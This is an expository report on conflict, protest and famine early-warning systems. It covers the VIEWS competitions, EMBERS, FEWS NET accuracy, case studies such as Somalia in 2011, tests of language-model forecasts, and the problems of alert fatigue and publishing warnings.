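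For the second competition, 13 teams submitted 24 entries in June 2024. They forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025 using data up to April 2024, so the shortest lead time was three months. The organisers stored the forecasts until the outcomes were known, according to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), a paper by one of the entrants. This time teams had to give probabilities for a range of possible death tolls. Hegre and colleagues explain that in a tense but peaceful country the single most likely number of deaths is nearly always zero, even if there is a real risk of war.

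The main score is the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to numbers:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf{1}(x \ge y)\bigr)^2\,dx$$

*F(x)* is the forecast probability of at most *x* deaths, *y* is the actual number, and the bold 1 equals one if *x* is at least *y* and zero otherwise. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster is certain of zero deaths and another gives a 90 per cent chance of zero deaths and a 10 per cent chance of 100. If nobody dies, the first scores 0 and the second scores 1. If 100 people die, the first scores 100 and the second scores 81. The second forecaster does better on average whenever the true chance of the 100 deaths is above 5 per cent.

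Entries also had to beat simple benchmarks. One always forecasts zero deaths. Another, called Conflictology, treats a cell's death tolls from the last 12 available months as 12 equally likely outcomes, and a variant adds the death tolls of neighbouring cells. The table compares these benchmarks with the tree model of Mittermaier and colleagues in grid-level backtests.

| Year | Always zero | Conflictology | Conflictology with neighbours | Tree model |
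|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.147 | 0.130 |
| 2019 | 0.115 | 0.118 | 0.107 | 0.101 |
| 2020 | 0.132 | 0.128 | 0.123 | 0.118 |
| 2021 | 0.940 | 0.930 | 0.928 | 0.925 |
| 2022 | 1.138 | 1.142 | 1.131 | 1.127 |
| 2023 | 0.224 | 0.524 | 0.250 | 0.215 |

The tree model had the best score every year. It beat a forecast of zero deaths everywhere by 10 to 12 per cent in the first three years, under 2 per cent in 2021 and 2022, and 4 per cent in 2023. Lower scores are better, and the zero forecast's score is the average number of deaths per cell and month. That average was about ten times as high in 2022 as in 2019, largely because of the war in Ethiopia, and all the models' scores rose with it. The models improved on the zero forecast for ordinary violence, but hardly at all for the deadliest war of the period.

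Mittermaier and colleagues argue that even small differences in this score matter, because more than 99 per cent of cells have no deaths in an average month and every forecast gets those nearly right. They tested this with simulated forecasts, and also found that their models clearly beat the benchmarks in countries that had violence that year.

Conflictology's high score in 2023 shows that the ends of wars are also hard to forecast. Forecasts for that year used data through October 2022, when fighting in northern Ethiopia was intense, and the two sides signed a ceasefire a few days after the data ended. A benchmark that assumed October's death toll would continue into 2023 scored 9.75, about 44 times worse than always forecasting zero.

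The simple benchmark, Conflictology, led on the true forecasts for a long time. PRIO reported that, as of February 2025, it ranked first for both countries and grid cells. Mittermaier and colleagues later reported that their models had finished first among the entries at the grid level, but this does not establish whether they also beat the benchmark.

### Why new wars are harder than old ones

A forecast can be highly accurate and still miss every new war, as an invented example of 1,000 country-years shows. In 100 of them the country is at war, and 90 of these wars continue into the next year. In the other 900 the country is at peace, and war breaks out the next year in 18 of them. A rule that predicts no change from one year to the next is right in 972 of the 1,000 cases. It catches 90 of the 108 country-years of war, a hit rate of 83 per cent, with a precision of 90 per cent, but it misses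 all 18 outbreaks.

So a system can score very well and still be useless for prevention. Testing whether it can warn of new wars means leaving out the countries already at war, which leaves 18 outbreaks in 900 peaceful country-years. The base rate then falls from 11 to 2 per cent, and recent deaths, the most informative input, are zero in nearly all of those country-years.

Slow-changing indicators such as poverty and weak institutions help little with timing, which is why Mittermaier and colleagues find that current systems are much better at identifying dangerous places than dangerous months. Their model put the chance of violence in 2018 below 1 per cent for a cell in Cameroon near the Nigerian border, where a considerable number of people died. In the first competition, almost every country-level model missed the outbreak in Tanzania in October 2020, when Islamist fighters crossed the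 border from Mozambique.

News text is the most promising source of earlier signals, because newspapers report tension before anyone is killed. Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh sort millions of articles into topics and use changes in each topic's share to forecast the start of conflicts, including in countries with no recent violence. Their model was among the best at the country level in the first VIEWS competition.

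Foreseeing a new, smaller war does little to improve a model's standard scores. According to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), 77 countries had at least one conflict death in the twelve months from August 2024, but Ukraine alone had 57,166, more than three times as many as any other. A 10 per cent error for Ukraine is over 5,700 deaths, so forecasting that war slightly better can improve a model's score more than foreseeing the outbreak of a smaller one.

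### What forecasters had published before four wars

The entries to the first VIEWS competition were recorded just before war began in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, in early November 2020. Almost every country-level model had predicted a larger increase in deaths in Ethiopia in October than occurred. The models' accuracy dropped in February 2021, when violence in Tigray escalated abruptly and more than 1,300 people died that month. The models therefore predicted that violence in Ethiopia would worsen, but they did not predict the scale of the war.

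VIEWS had no forecast for Ukraine before the Russian invasion of 24 February 2022, because it covered only Africa and, more recently, the Middle East. A model based on past deaths would have been of little use anyway. Fighting in the eastern Donbas region had continued at a low level for years, so all 12 outcomes in a Conflictology forecast would have shown similar low-level fighting. Starting in early December 2021, nearly 12 weeks before the invasion, the US government correctly warned in public that Russia was planning a large offensive. It relied on satellite images of troops and on secret intelligence, and several European governments still did not believe it.

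In Sudan, fighting between the army and a rival paramilitary force broke out in the capital, Khartoum, on 15 April 2023. ACLED's *Sudan Situation Update* (2023) counts more than 1,800 deaths in the first five weeks, and three times as much violence as in the five weeks before. Western diplomats had not expected the fighting, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘The worst of worst-case scenarios’*, although residents said they had been warning for months that both sides were mobilising. VIEWS covered Sudan, but the 2023 scores of Mittermaier and colleagues are averages over all 13,110 cells, so they do not show whether any model forecast a raised risk for Khartoum.

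Before the 2026 war involving Iran, the forecasts that attracted most attention were prices on betting markets. As the United States moved troops and equipment to the Middle East, Kalshi and Polymarket offered bets on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would lose power by March. Sornette reports that the Kalshi market reached $54 million. Such prices can reflect what insiders know, which makes them useful as warnings but also raises ethical problems. They are weaker evidence that outsiders could have predicted the war, and a bet on whether one leader loses power forecasts fighting only indirectly.

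Israel and Iran fought for 12 days in June 2025, so a Conflictology forecast for early 2026 would have included one month of heavy fighting among its 12 equally likely outcomes, putting the chance of another at about 8 per cent a month. That would have been a reasonable estimate of the background risk, but it would have been the same whether or not American aircraft carriers were on the way.

### EMBERS: protests with a date and a city

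Protests are easier to foresee than wars because organisers have to tell people when and where to come. EMBERS, a system led by researchers at Virginia Tech, used such information to forecast protests in ten Latin American countries. From November 2012 it automatically emailed its alerts to IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The non-profit organisation MITRE scored the alerts against a monthly list of protests that its analysts compiled from newspapers. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes the design.

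The system took in tweets, Facebook event pages, news, blogs, exchange rates, counts of events from GDELT and ICEWS, and the number of people using the anonymity network Tor. Software identified the language of each text, the place it was about and any dates it mentioned, turning "tomorrow" into a calendar date. Five models then worked side by side:

- The planned-protest model looked for phrases such as "call to strike" in the same sentence as a future date.
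- The volume model estimated the chance of a protest from daily counts of protest-related words, together with the economic and event data.
- The query-expansion model started from a few words like "march" and added terms that appeared alongside them on Twitter. In Venezuela it picked up protests over a shortage of toilet paper.
- The cascade model measured how calls to action spread from user to user on Twitter.
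- The baseline model ignored the news and forecast that combinations of city, cause, group and weekday that had occurred at least twice in three months would occur again.

A final step merged duplicates and suppressed alerts likely to be poor. About 40 alerts a day remained, each with a date, a city, a cause, a type of protester and a probability.

MITRE gave each alert up to one point for each of the first four. For example, an alert would earn 3.05 out of 4 (0.71 + 0.67 + 0.67 + 1) if it was two days off, named the right state but the wrong city, gave the right cause but wrongly predicted violence, and named the right group. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) compares the results with IARPA's targets, which are in brackets in the table. Recall is the share of protests that had a matching alert.

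| Measure | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time in days | 3.9 (1) | 7.5 (3) | 9.8 (7) |
| Quality score, out of 4 | 2.57 (3.0) | 3.1 (3.25) | 3.4 (3.5) |
| Precision | 0.59 (0.50) | 0.94 (0.65) | 0.87 (0.80) |
| Recall | 0.80 (0.50) | 0.65 (0.65) | 0.79 (0.80) |
| Probability score | 0.72 (0.60) | 0.89 (0.70) | 0.88 (0.85) |

This is one of the best records in early warning, because the forecasts were live and outsiders scored them. But the scoring rules were lenient. An alert could match any protest in the same country within seven days of the predicted date, and the ten countries had hundreds of protests a month, so in a busy country most alerts would match one. Lead time was measured to the day a newspaper reported the protest, so an alert sent after the protest itself could still count as early. The baseline model also issued its alerts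 two weeks ahead, which raised the average lead time without any information about a coming protest.

EMBERS's probabilities contributed little to its probability score, which is one minus the Brier score. A forecaster who gave every alert in the last column a probability of 87 per cent would have scored 0.887, slightly more than EMBERS did. In a month that Ramakrishnan and colleagues analysed in detail, the baseline model had a quality score of 3.0 and none of the other four models scored higher, but the combined system scored 3.11. In 2013 EMBERS also produced almost twice as many perfect alerts as a comparison model that used only the rate of recent protests.

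EMBERS was most valuable when protests suddenly multiplied. In June 2013, when a rise in bus fares set off huge demonstrations in Brazil, EMBERS missed the start but followed their growth and spread, and issued an alert the day before 5,000 people clashed with police in Fortaleza. In October 2014 it forecast the rise in protests over 43 missing Mexican students about three days ahead. When the same movement chose 1 December for a national protest, EMBERS forecast a nationwide event but missed its size and most of the cities. People on Twitter had written the date as "#1Dmx", which the software did not recognise.

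In March 2015 EMBERS missed the sudden growth of protests against Brazil's president for a similar reason. The team had switched to a new program for reading dates and adapted it to Portuguese by translating the Spanish rules, which did not work well enough. This routine update damaged the planned-protest model, which depended on those dates and was the system's best source of warnings in Brazil, the largest country it covered.

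Muthiah and colleagues also tested the system with some of its sources removed. Without social media, recall fell by a third but lead time increased by 30 per cent, because calls to protest tend to appear in the news before the discussion on Twitter. They acknowledge that governments could use such forecasts to suppress protests, but argue that a government that learns of a grievance early may also address it, and that accountable institutions have to provide the safeguard.

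### Forecasting clashes and asylum applications

ACLED's Conflict Alert System (CAST) uses ACLED's own data to predict how many battles, explosions or remote attacks, and attacks on civilians will take place in each country and its provinces over the coming months. Event counts are steadier than death counts because one massacre cannot dominate them, but a raid that kills one person counts as much as a raid that kills fifty. Organisations that want to know where travel is becoming dangerous may prefer event counts, while institutions such as the EU, whose conflict early-warning system combines statistical scores with expert judgement, are more concerned with the size of a war.

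Some consequences of violence are easier to forecast than the violence itself, because people who flee need time to travel. In 2022 Marcello Carammia, Stefano Iacus and Teddy Wilkin published a system that forecasts asylum applications in EU countries up to four weeks ahead. It combines GDELT data on events in the countries of origin, Google searches, detections of irregular border crossings and past asylum statistics. The system has a separate model for each pair of origin and destination countries, such as Afghanistan and Germany. It re-estimates each model on a moving window of recent weeks and drops variables that no longer help, much as the flu model ARGO does with old search terms.

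Carammia and Iacus had used a similar method in the first VIEWS competition, where it often predicted changes in war deaths that were far too large. The method suits asylum applications better, because they arrive steadily and the number in one week is a good predictor of the number in the next. But when a new war starts, applications may not reflect how many people are fleeing. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU gave Ukrainians temporary protection without requiring them to apply for asylum, so millions of refugees hardly appeared in the series the system was built to forecast.

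### Can language models forecast conflict?

Language models could in principle use information that event data leave out, such as speeches, rumours and the history of a dispute. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-2 could forecast violence one month ahead in Ethiopia, Sudan, Somalia, Israel and Iran between 2020 and 2024. The models had to choose between escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict and peace, and to estimate the number of deaths. In one version they relied on their training alone, and in the other they also received a summary of the previous three months' news and the weekly death tolls for the past 12 weeks.

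Nemkova and colleagues' table suggests that their model gave every month in a country the same label. For each of the five countries, the average hit rate across the labels is exactly one divided by the number of labels, as it would be for such a model. They cite an accuracy of 83 per cent for Somalia without news, using labels derived from GPT-4's estimates of deaths, as a sign that the model had learned useful general patterns, but that figure is the share of months in which the single label was right.

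News seemed to improve forecasts of the number of deaths. GPT-4's average error fell from 176 deaths a month to 97 for Iran and from 218 to 94 for Israel, but rose slightly for Sudan and Somalia. The Israeli result is doubtful because every figure for GPT-4 with news is identical to the figure for LLaMA-2 without news, so somebody probably copied a column by mistake. The rest of the gain can't be credited to the news either, since a model that receives 12 weeks of death tolls can simply carry them forward. Both models are also far weaker than those of late 2026, and their training data covered part of the period, so the test is weak evidence of what language models can do now.

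*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) has a more careful design. Its language model predicts whether deaths over the next 14 days will exceed the two-week baseline by more than 30 per cent, using 60 days of ACLED data, economic indicators and the forecasts of two conventional machine-learning models. The main test has 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine between late 2023 and early 2026, all later than the training cases. A further 300 cases come from 12 other countries, including Iran, and the researchers did not adjust the system after seeing those results.

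Deaths escalated in 21 per cent of the main cases, so a forecaster who always predicted no escalation would be right 79 per cent of the time. The hit rate can be measured on only about 65 escalations. A language model that did well on this test would be useful to an aid agency deciding where to send trucks next week, but the test doesn't measure whether a model can predict the start of a war in a peaceful country, because all five countries were already at war.

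## Warning of famine from weather, prices and field reports

Hunger usually builds more slowly than fighting. A failed rainy season leads to a poor harvest, then to higher food prices and thinner animals, and only later to starvation, so analysts have several chances to foresee it. The best-known organisation that looks for these signs is the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US Agency for International Development (USAID) set up in 1985, just after famines had killed more than a million people in Africa.

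### Five phases and three tests for famine

FEWS NET reports its forecasts on the scale of the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of UN agencies, aid organisations and governments. The table's ranges for malnutrition and deaths follow a USAID guide (2022).

| Phase | What households face | Children acutely malnourished | Deaths per 10,000 people per day |
|---|---|---|---|
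| 1 Minimal | They can meet their essential needs | Under 5% | Under 1 |
| 2 Stressed | Just enough food, but too little money for some other needs | 5–10% | Under 1 |
| 3 Crisis | Gaps in what they eat | 10–15% | Under 1 |
| 4 Emergency | Large gaps | 15–30% | 1–2 |
| 5 Famine | Starvation | At least 30% | At least 2 |

An area's phase is the worst one that at least 20 per cent of its households have reached or passed. Suppose 5 per cent of a district's households are in phase 5, 12 per cent in phase 4 and 25 per cent in phase 3. Phases 4 and 5 together make up only 17 per cent, but adding phase 3 brings the total to 42 per cent, so the district is in phase 3 even though one household in 20 is starving. In its factsheet, the IPC (2025) calls such households "Catastrophe" and uses "Famine" only for whole areas.

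An area is classified as in famine only if at least 20 per cent of households have an extreme lack of food, at least 30 per cent of young children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day. In a district of 100,000 people, that death rate means 20 deaths a day, or 1,800 in three months. The disaster is therefore well under way by the time famine is classified, and an early warning has to come long before then.

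In a war, analysts often cannot measure all three. According to FEWS NET (2024), they can then use the label "Famine Likely" if the available evidence suggests famine. The Famine Review Committee, a group of independent experts, checks the most serious cases.

### How FEWS NET looks eight months ahead

FEWS NET publishes full outlooks in February, June and October, each covering the next eight months. Its *How We Make Projections* sets out eight steps. Analysts classify the present situation, write down assumptions about the coming months, and work out how those conditions would affect poor households' income and food. They then choose a phase for each area and list events that could change the result.

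The assumptions about rain depend on how far ahead the analysts are looking. As Magadzire, Galu and Verdin explain in *How climate forecasts strengthen food security*, analysts working six to eight months ahead have little more than the historical record. At shorter range, they use links between local rainfall and sea temperatures, such as those in the tropical Pacific during El Niño. Seasonal forecasts become useful three to six months ahead. Once the rains begin, satellites and rain gauges show how much has fallen. Climate scientists review the draft assumptions every month.

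Satellites also show how plants are doing. Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, so analysts compute a vegetation index from the reflected amounts *R* and *N*:

$$\text{NDVI} = \frac{N-R}{N+R}$$

On a vegetation index calculated from reflected light, a green field that reflects 50 per cent of the near-infrared and 8 per cent of the red scores 0.72, while a parched field that reflects 30 and 20 per cent scores 0.2. Another index is the water a crop could take up as a percentage of the water it needs. If maize needs 500 millimetres over the season and gets 300, the index is 60 per cent, and the harvest will be poor.

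Funk, Shukla and colleagues, in *Recognizing the Famine Early Warning Systems Network*, use the Ethiopian drought of 2015 as an example. In May the Pacific was more than 1°C warmer than normal, which often means drought in Ethiopia, and the spring rains had already been poor in many places. A month later, soil moisture maps could show which areas were exceptionally dry. Halfway through the season a crop index gave a first estimate of the harvest, and at the end detailed images of vegetation showed what had grown. The warning became more certain and more local at each stage, but there was less time to act on it.

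Many people starve while there is food in the market, so a drought map does not show who will go hungry. Suppose a herding family of six needs 110 kilograms of maize a month. In a normal year a goat sells for $60 and maize costs 50 cents a kilogram, so one goat buys 120 kilograms. In a drought, thousands of families sell thin goats at once. If a goat now sells for $30 and maize costs $1 a kilogram, it buys 30 kilograms, enough for about eight days. Analysts therefore need price forecasts and a description of how people in each area make a living. FEWS NET's *Guidance Documents* also cover herd sizes, malnutrition and expected food aid.

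Analysts combine this evidence by judgment, without a formula, and publish the most likely scenario, so a famine that is possible but unlikely would not appear on the map. For such cases FEWS NET issues a separate "risk of Famine" statement. Drought is always possible in the Horn of Africa, for example, so analysts add the statement only when severe drought has become moderately likely and could credibly lead to famine within the projection period (FEWS NET, 2025).

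### How often the projections are right

Evaluators usually compare a FEWS NET projection with FEWS NET's own later assessment of the same area for the projected period. *How accurate is food security early warning?* (Choularton and Krishnamurthy, 2019) did this for Ethiopia from January 2011 to June 2017 and found high accuracy overall. Accuracy was lower in the north-east, where food is often short, and fell significantly during the El Niño of 2015 and 2016. Results were mixed for areas that were moving into a food crisis, which is when a warning matters most. A later study of the Horn of Africa, *Dealing with uncertainty in famine predictions* (Krishnamurthy, Choularton and Kareiva), found that moves into crisis were easier to predict where they happened often, possibly because analysts understood the causes better.

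*Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa* (Backer and Billing, 2021) found that 84 per cent of projections for 25 countries from 2009 to 2020 were correct. Accuracy dropped sharply as hunger worsened, and the errors tended to overstate hunger. The study compared maps cell by cell on a regular grid, so a large district counted many times. *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (Bertetti and colleagues, 2024) counted each of FEWS NET's own areas once, in 24 African countries and Yemen since 2016. It put the accuracy of near-term projections at 78 per cent, with 98.7 per cent no more than one phase off.

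But a rule that every area would stay in its present phase was right 76 per cent of the time, only two points below FEWS NET's score. About a quarter of areas therefore changed phase between one report and the next. FEWS NET gained on the rule each time it correctly forecast a change, and fell back each time it forecast a change in an area that stayed stable. A lead of two points means that, among 100 areas, its correct forecasts of change outnumbered its false ones by only two, for example by 12 to 10. As in forecasts of war, most of the accuracy comes from places where nothing changed.

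Accuracy also varied between countries, from about 92 per cent in Uganda and Cameroon, where conditions are steadier, to 60 per cent in South Sudan, where fighting breaks out suddenly, and 57 per cent in Somalia. The projections for Somalia in late 2019, when heavy rain and floods followed a long drought, were among the least accurate on record. In mid-2020 FEWS NET overestimated the effect of COVID-19, and the emergency it predicted in parts of Yemen and Sudan did not occur.

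The most recent test, Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues' *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action* (2026), compared FEWS NET's projections for Somalia between 2017 and 2025 with the IPC's own. FEWS NET's projections were right 61.8 per cent of the time, too high in 26.6 per cent of cases and too low in 11.6 per cent. The IPC's figures were 64.5, 22.0 and 13.6 per cent. FEWS NET's projections usually covered four to eight months ahead, further than the IPC's, so the small difference does not show that the IPC is better. For both, fewer than half of the projections of phases 3 and 4 were right, and areas projected to reach phase 4 ended up in a lower phase more often than in phase 4. There were too few famine projections to score.

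Projecting too much hunger may be reasonable, since missing a famine is much worse than sending food that turns out to be unnecessary. Some projections may also look too high because the later assessments used to check them are too low. *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity* (Tasoff, 2025) reports on a study in *Nature Food* that re-examined nearly 10,000 IPC assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023. From the same data, the researchers counted 293.1 million people in phase 3 or worse, while the IPC had counted 226.9 million. A suspiciously large number of areas fell just short of the 20 per cent threshold for phase 3, especially where the data conflicted. The researchers think that the committees feared being accused of exaggeration.

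As with financial crises, some apparent false alarms may be warnings that prompted enough food aid to keep the area out of the predicted phase. This cannot explain every error, because FEWS NET's forecasts already account for the aid it expects.

### Somalia in 2011

FEWS NET issued its first warning of the East African drought in August 2010. It later warned that poor rains between April and June 2011 would bring an extreme crisis, and called for large-scale assistance. In March 2011 it warned specifically of famine if those rains failed, according to its *When early warning is not enough* (2012). The rains failed, and the UN declared famine in two regions on 20 July 2011 and in four more within two months. FEWS NET and a UN unit for Somalia had produced 78 bulletins and given more than 50 briefings in the year before the first declaration.

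Donors hardly reacted until the famine declaration. *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012) shows that the UN's appeal for Somalia had received $309 million by 20 July and $625 million by 20 August, so it raised more in that month than in the previous seven. The warnings had not led the aid agencies to ask for more money either.

ENN's *Mortality in Somalia during food insecurity and famine (2010-2012)* reports an estimated 258,000 excess deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, including 133,000 among children under five. According to FEWS NET (2013), the deaths amounted to 4.6 per cent of the population of southern and central Somalia and 10 per cent of its young children. At the peak, there were about 30,000 excess deaths a month.

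The first warning came 11 months before the famine declaration, and the specific famine warning, in March, came about four months before it. Deaths began to rise in late 2010, a few months after the first warning and well before the March one, so donors who waited for certainty waited until people were already dying.

Somalia was an unusually hard place to help. The Islamist group al-Shabaab controlled the famine areas and had banned most large aid organisations, and American and other anti-terrorism rules discouraged donors from sending food that the group might seize. Warnings had also become routine, and one aid worker told Bailey that "the map of Somalia is painted red every year". But donors also reacted late to accurate warnings in Ethiopia and Kenya during the same drought, and in Niger in 2005, so Somalia's war does not fully explain the late response.

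### Somalia in 2017 and 2022

In October and December 2016, FEWS NET predicted the next major drought. This time food aid reached Somalia in early 2017, before the March to May rains failed. According to Funk and colleagues, the aid helped prevent a repeat of the runaway prices of 2011, and no famine followed. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) estimated that the 2017–18 crisis killed about 45,000 people, less than a fifth of the number in 2010–12.

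Funk and many of the co-authors work with FEWS NET and give some of the credit to its better forecasts. Those forecasts probably didn't make the main difference, because the warnings of 2010 and 2011 had already been good enough. In 2017 aid workers could reach more of the country, and donors remembered 2011. The outcome is therefore stronger evidence that early aid saves lives than that the science had improved.

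In September 2022, after several failed rainy seasons, the IPC projected famine in two Somali districts by the end of the year. Aid increased and the IPC never classified the districts as being in famine, so under strict scoring the projection would count as a false alarm. But UNICEF's *New study estimates that 71,000 drought-related "excess" deaths may have occurred* describes a famine "narrowly averted" and many deaths between 2022 and 2024. By that estimate, the crisis killed more people than the 2017–18 crisis, although neither reached the official famine threshold.

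### Sudan, Gaza and the fight over data

In August 2024 the Famine Review Committee concluded that there was famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in the Sudanese region of Darfur. By December it had identified famine in five areas, and Sudan's government withdrew from the IPC just before that finding was published. In November 2025 the IPC also found famine in the besieged cities of El Fasher and Kadugli. The war kept survey teams out of much of the country, so areas that the IPC could not classify were not necessarily better off.

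Analysts disagreed about whether there was famine in Gaza. In March 2024 the IPC projected that famine would begin in the north by May. FEWS NET later concluded that it had probably begun in April, but the IPC's Famine Review Committee found the evidence insufficient, partly because FEWS NET had not counted some commercial and private food deliveries. In December 2024 FEWS NET withdrew a new famine warning for northern Gaza after the US ambassador to Israel objected that it had greatly overestimated how many people were still there. Famine judgements depend heavily on population estimates. If ten people a day die from hunger and disease, the daily death rate is 1.4 per 10,000 in a population of 70,000, which is below the famine threshold, but 6.7 per 10,000 in a population of 15,000, which is above it.

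On 22 August 2025 the IPC announced that famine was occurring in Gaza City and the area around it. Israel rejected this, arguing among other things that the IPC had lowered its malnutrition threshold from 30 to 15 per cent. But the two thresholds apply to different measurements, 30 per cent to children who weigh too little for their height and 15 per cent to children with very thin upper arms, which health workers can check with a tape. Far fewer children usually fail the arm test. In Gaza City, 16.5 per cent failed it in early July.

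Israel's objection about deaths was stronger, because the committee had to infer from incomplete records that the death rate had reached the threshold. The classification was therefore a judgement based on reasonable evidence, which the IPC's rules allow. After a ceasefire began in October and more food came in, the IPC found in December that no part of Gaza was still in famine.

### Statistical forecasts and 11 million news articles

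Analysts need weeks to prepare an outlook, and governments and donors may pressure them. Statistical models are faster, and their results are harder to influence, at least once someone has set the inputs. World Bank researchers tested such models in *Predicting Food Crises* (Andrée, Chamorro and colleagues, 2020). The models' forecasts of new food crises compared well with the analysts', particularly at longer horizons.

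In *Predicting food crises using news streams* (2023), Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger used news articles to forecast food crises. They collected 11.2 million articles about food-insecure countries, published between 1980 and 2020. Software picked out phrases that the articles described as causes of food insecurity, then searched for other phrases with similar meanings. The researchers measured how often these phrases appeared in news about each district and gave the results to a model, along with conventional data such as prices, rainfall and conflict.

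They tested the model on 21 countries between July 2009 and July 2020. Adding the news substantially improved predictions for individual districts up to 12 months ahead, compared with models that used only the conventional data. In an earlier version of the study, covering 15 countries, adding news increased the number of crises predicted up to three months ahead by 32 per cent. If a model without news predicted 50 crises out of 100, one with news would predict 66. News probably helps because a newspaper can report locusts or a blocked road long before anyone publishes a price survey.

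These results come from backtests of models trained to predict FEWS NET's phases. FEWS NET's analysts read the news too, so a model may partly be predicting their judgments rather than how hungry people will be. It would also inherit any tendency they have to put uncertain areas in too low a phase. Seyffer and colleagues cite a 2024 model by Busker and others that forecasts phases up to 12 months ahead and does about as well as FEWS NET in herding areas. All such models still need regular assessments of hunger on the ground for training and checking.

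### The shutdown of 2025

In late January 2025 the US government froze foreign aid and ordered FEWS NET to stop work. Its website and public archive of past projections went offline, and it did not publish its February outlook.

The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies had approved a drought plan for Somalia in 2024 that released money only if both a rainfall index and FEWS NET's projections passed set levels. Losing the projections automatically left one of the two triggers without data. HeiGIT's *New paper*, the institute's summary of its own Seyffer study, notes that switching data sources can change when aid starts.

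The IPC's projections were the obvious substitute, but they are less frequent and less alarming. In some districts of central and southern Somalia, FEWS NET had projected phase 4 or worse for 20 to 30 per cent of months, and the IPC for no more than 10 per cent. An organisation that switched to the IPC and kept its old threshold would have acted much less often. Nobody has measured how much aid was late or missing because of the gap, and doing so would be hard because the US government was cutting aid at the same time.

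FEWS NET resumed work in stages. Its *Global Food Security Update* (2025), dated 20 May, covered the worst crises but did not give phases for individual districts or estimate how many people needed help. FEWS NET promised to restore both as operations grew. In June, FEWS NET and the IPC warned of a risk of famine in two counties of South Sudan, Nasir and Ulang. Field teams measured children's arms there in June and July and found 25.4 and 23.4 per cent acutely malnourished, according to the Food Security Portal (2025). Both figures were well above the 15 per cent famine threshold for the arm test, although neither county had been classified as in famine.

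## What happens after the alarm: checking, publishing, funding and acting

Donors hardly responded to accurate warnings of famine in Somalia in 2011 until the UN declared one. Good forecasts often lead to no action, because somebody still has to check the alarm, decide who may see it and pay for a response.

### Checking, and the cost of a full inbox

In most systems a few analysts decide which alarms are real. England's symptom-monitoring service had to screen about 80 alarms a day, which would take most of a working day at five minutes each. Only about one alarm every two weeks led to a public health alert.

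People checking for something rare often miss it. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in artificial images that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

More sensitive software can therefore make the whole system catch fewer outbreaks. Suppose a program flags 90 per cent of outbreaks but raises so many false alarms that analysts overlook 30 per cent of the outbreaks it flags. The system then catches 63 per cent. A stricter program that flags only 75 per cent, but raises few enough false alarms that analysts overlook only 7 per cent of those outbreaks, catches about 70 per cent.

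### Do false alarms make people ignore later ones?

The public sees only the warnings that pass these checks, but it may tire of them too. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect and still disagree about whether it exists, according to *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a study of flood warnings.

Some of the strongest evidence that false alarms make people less likely to heed later warnings comes from American tornadoes. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. The evidence from hurricanes is different. In 1996 the authorities told residents of South Carolina to evacuate for two hurricanes, both of which came ashore in North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the first false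 alarm had little influence on how residents responded to the second warning. People may forgive false alarms about hurricanes more easily because they can see on television that the storm was real and hit somewhere else.

Floods often produce this kind of near miss. France sets its flood alerts for a whole *département*, so a correct alert can look false to most of the people who receive it. *VigiFlood* (2020), a study built around a flood-warning game, found that 17.65 per cent of survey respondents reported being less vigilant after what they saw as a false alert. This is weak evidence because the survey appears, from its percentages, to have had only 34 respondents, most of whom had recently lived through a flood.

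Weather services act as if false alarms weaken the response to later warnings. If a missed flood is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, the rule is to warn when the probability of flooding exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). When *k* is 50, that threshold is about 2 per cent, but real services wait for much higher probabilities. *Socio-meteorology* cites an argument that this caution makes sense only if each false alarm also weakens later responses.

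*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) uses game theory to model people who revise their trust in an alarm each time they hear it, and concludes that authorities should announce drills. Suppose an office alarm sounds ten times, for eight drills, one fault and one fire. If nobody announces the drills, each alarm has a 10 per cent chance of signalling a real fire. If the employer announces them, an unannounced alarm has a 50 per cent chance. Accurate alerts can also wear people out. *Tale of Seven Alerts* (2021), on emergency messages to mobile phones, cites research showing that people stop taking in messages they receive too often.

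### Who gets to see the warning?

In finance, publishing a warning can cause the crisis it warns about. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 and holds 20 in cash and loans worth 85, so it is solvent with 5 to spare. If all the depositors want their money this week, the bank has to sell its loans in a hurry, perhaps for 80 per cent of their value. It then has only 88, and the last depositors in the queue lose 12 between them. Anyone who expects the others to run should therefore withdraw first, and a public warning gives every depositor a reason to expect a run.

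A public warning may have contributed to the failure of the American mortgage lender IndyMac. On 26 June 2008 Senator Charles Schumer published a letter warning regulators that the bank might fail. Depositors withdrew $1.3 billion in the next 11 working days, and the government closed the bank on 11 July. The bank's regulator blamed the letter, while the Treasury's inspector general later blamed years of reckless lending. Both explanations could be right, since runs mostly happen at banks that are already weak.

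A bubble forecast can cause its own failure in another way. If enough investors believe that a bubble will end between 17 and 27 July, they will sell on 16 July, and the bubble will end before the forecast dates.

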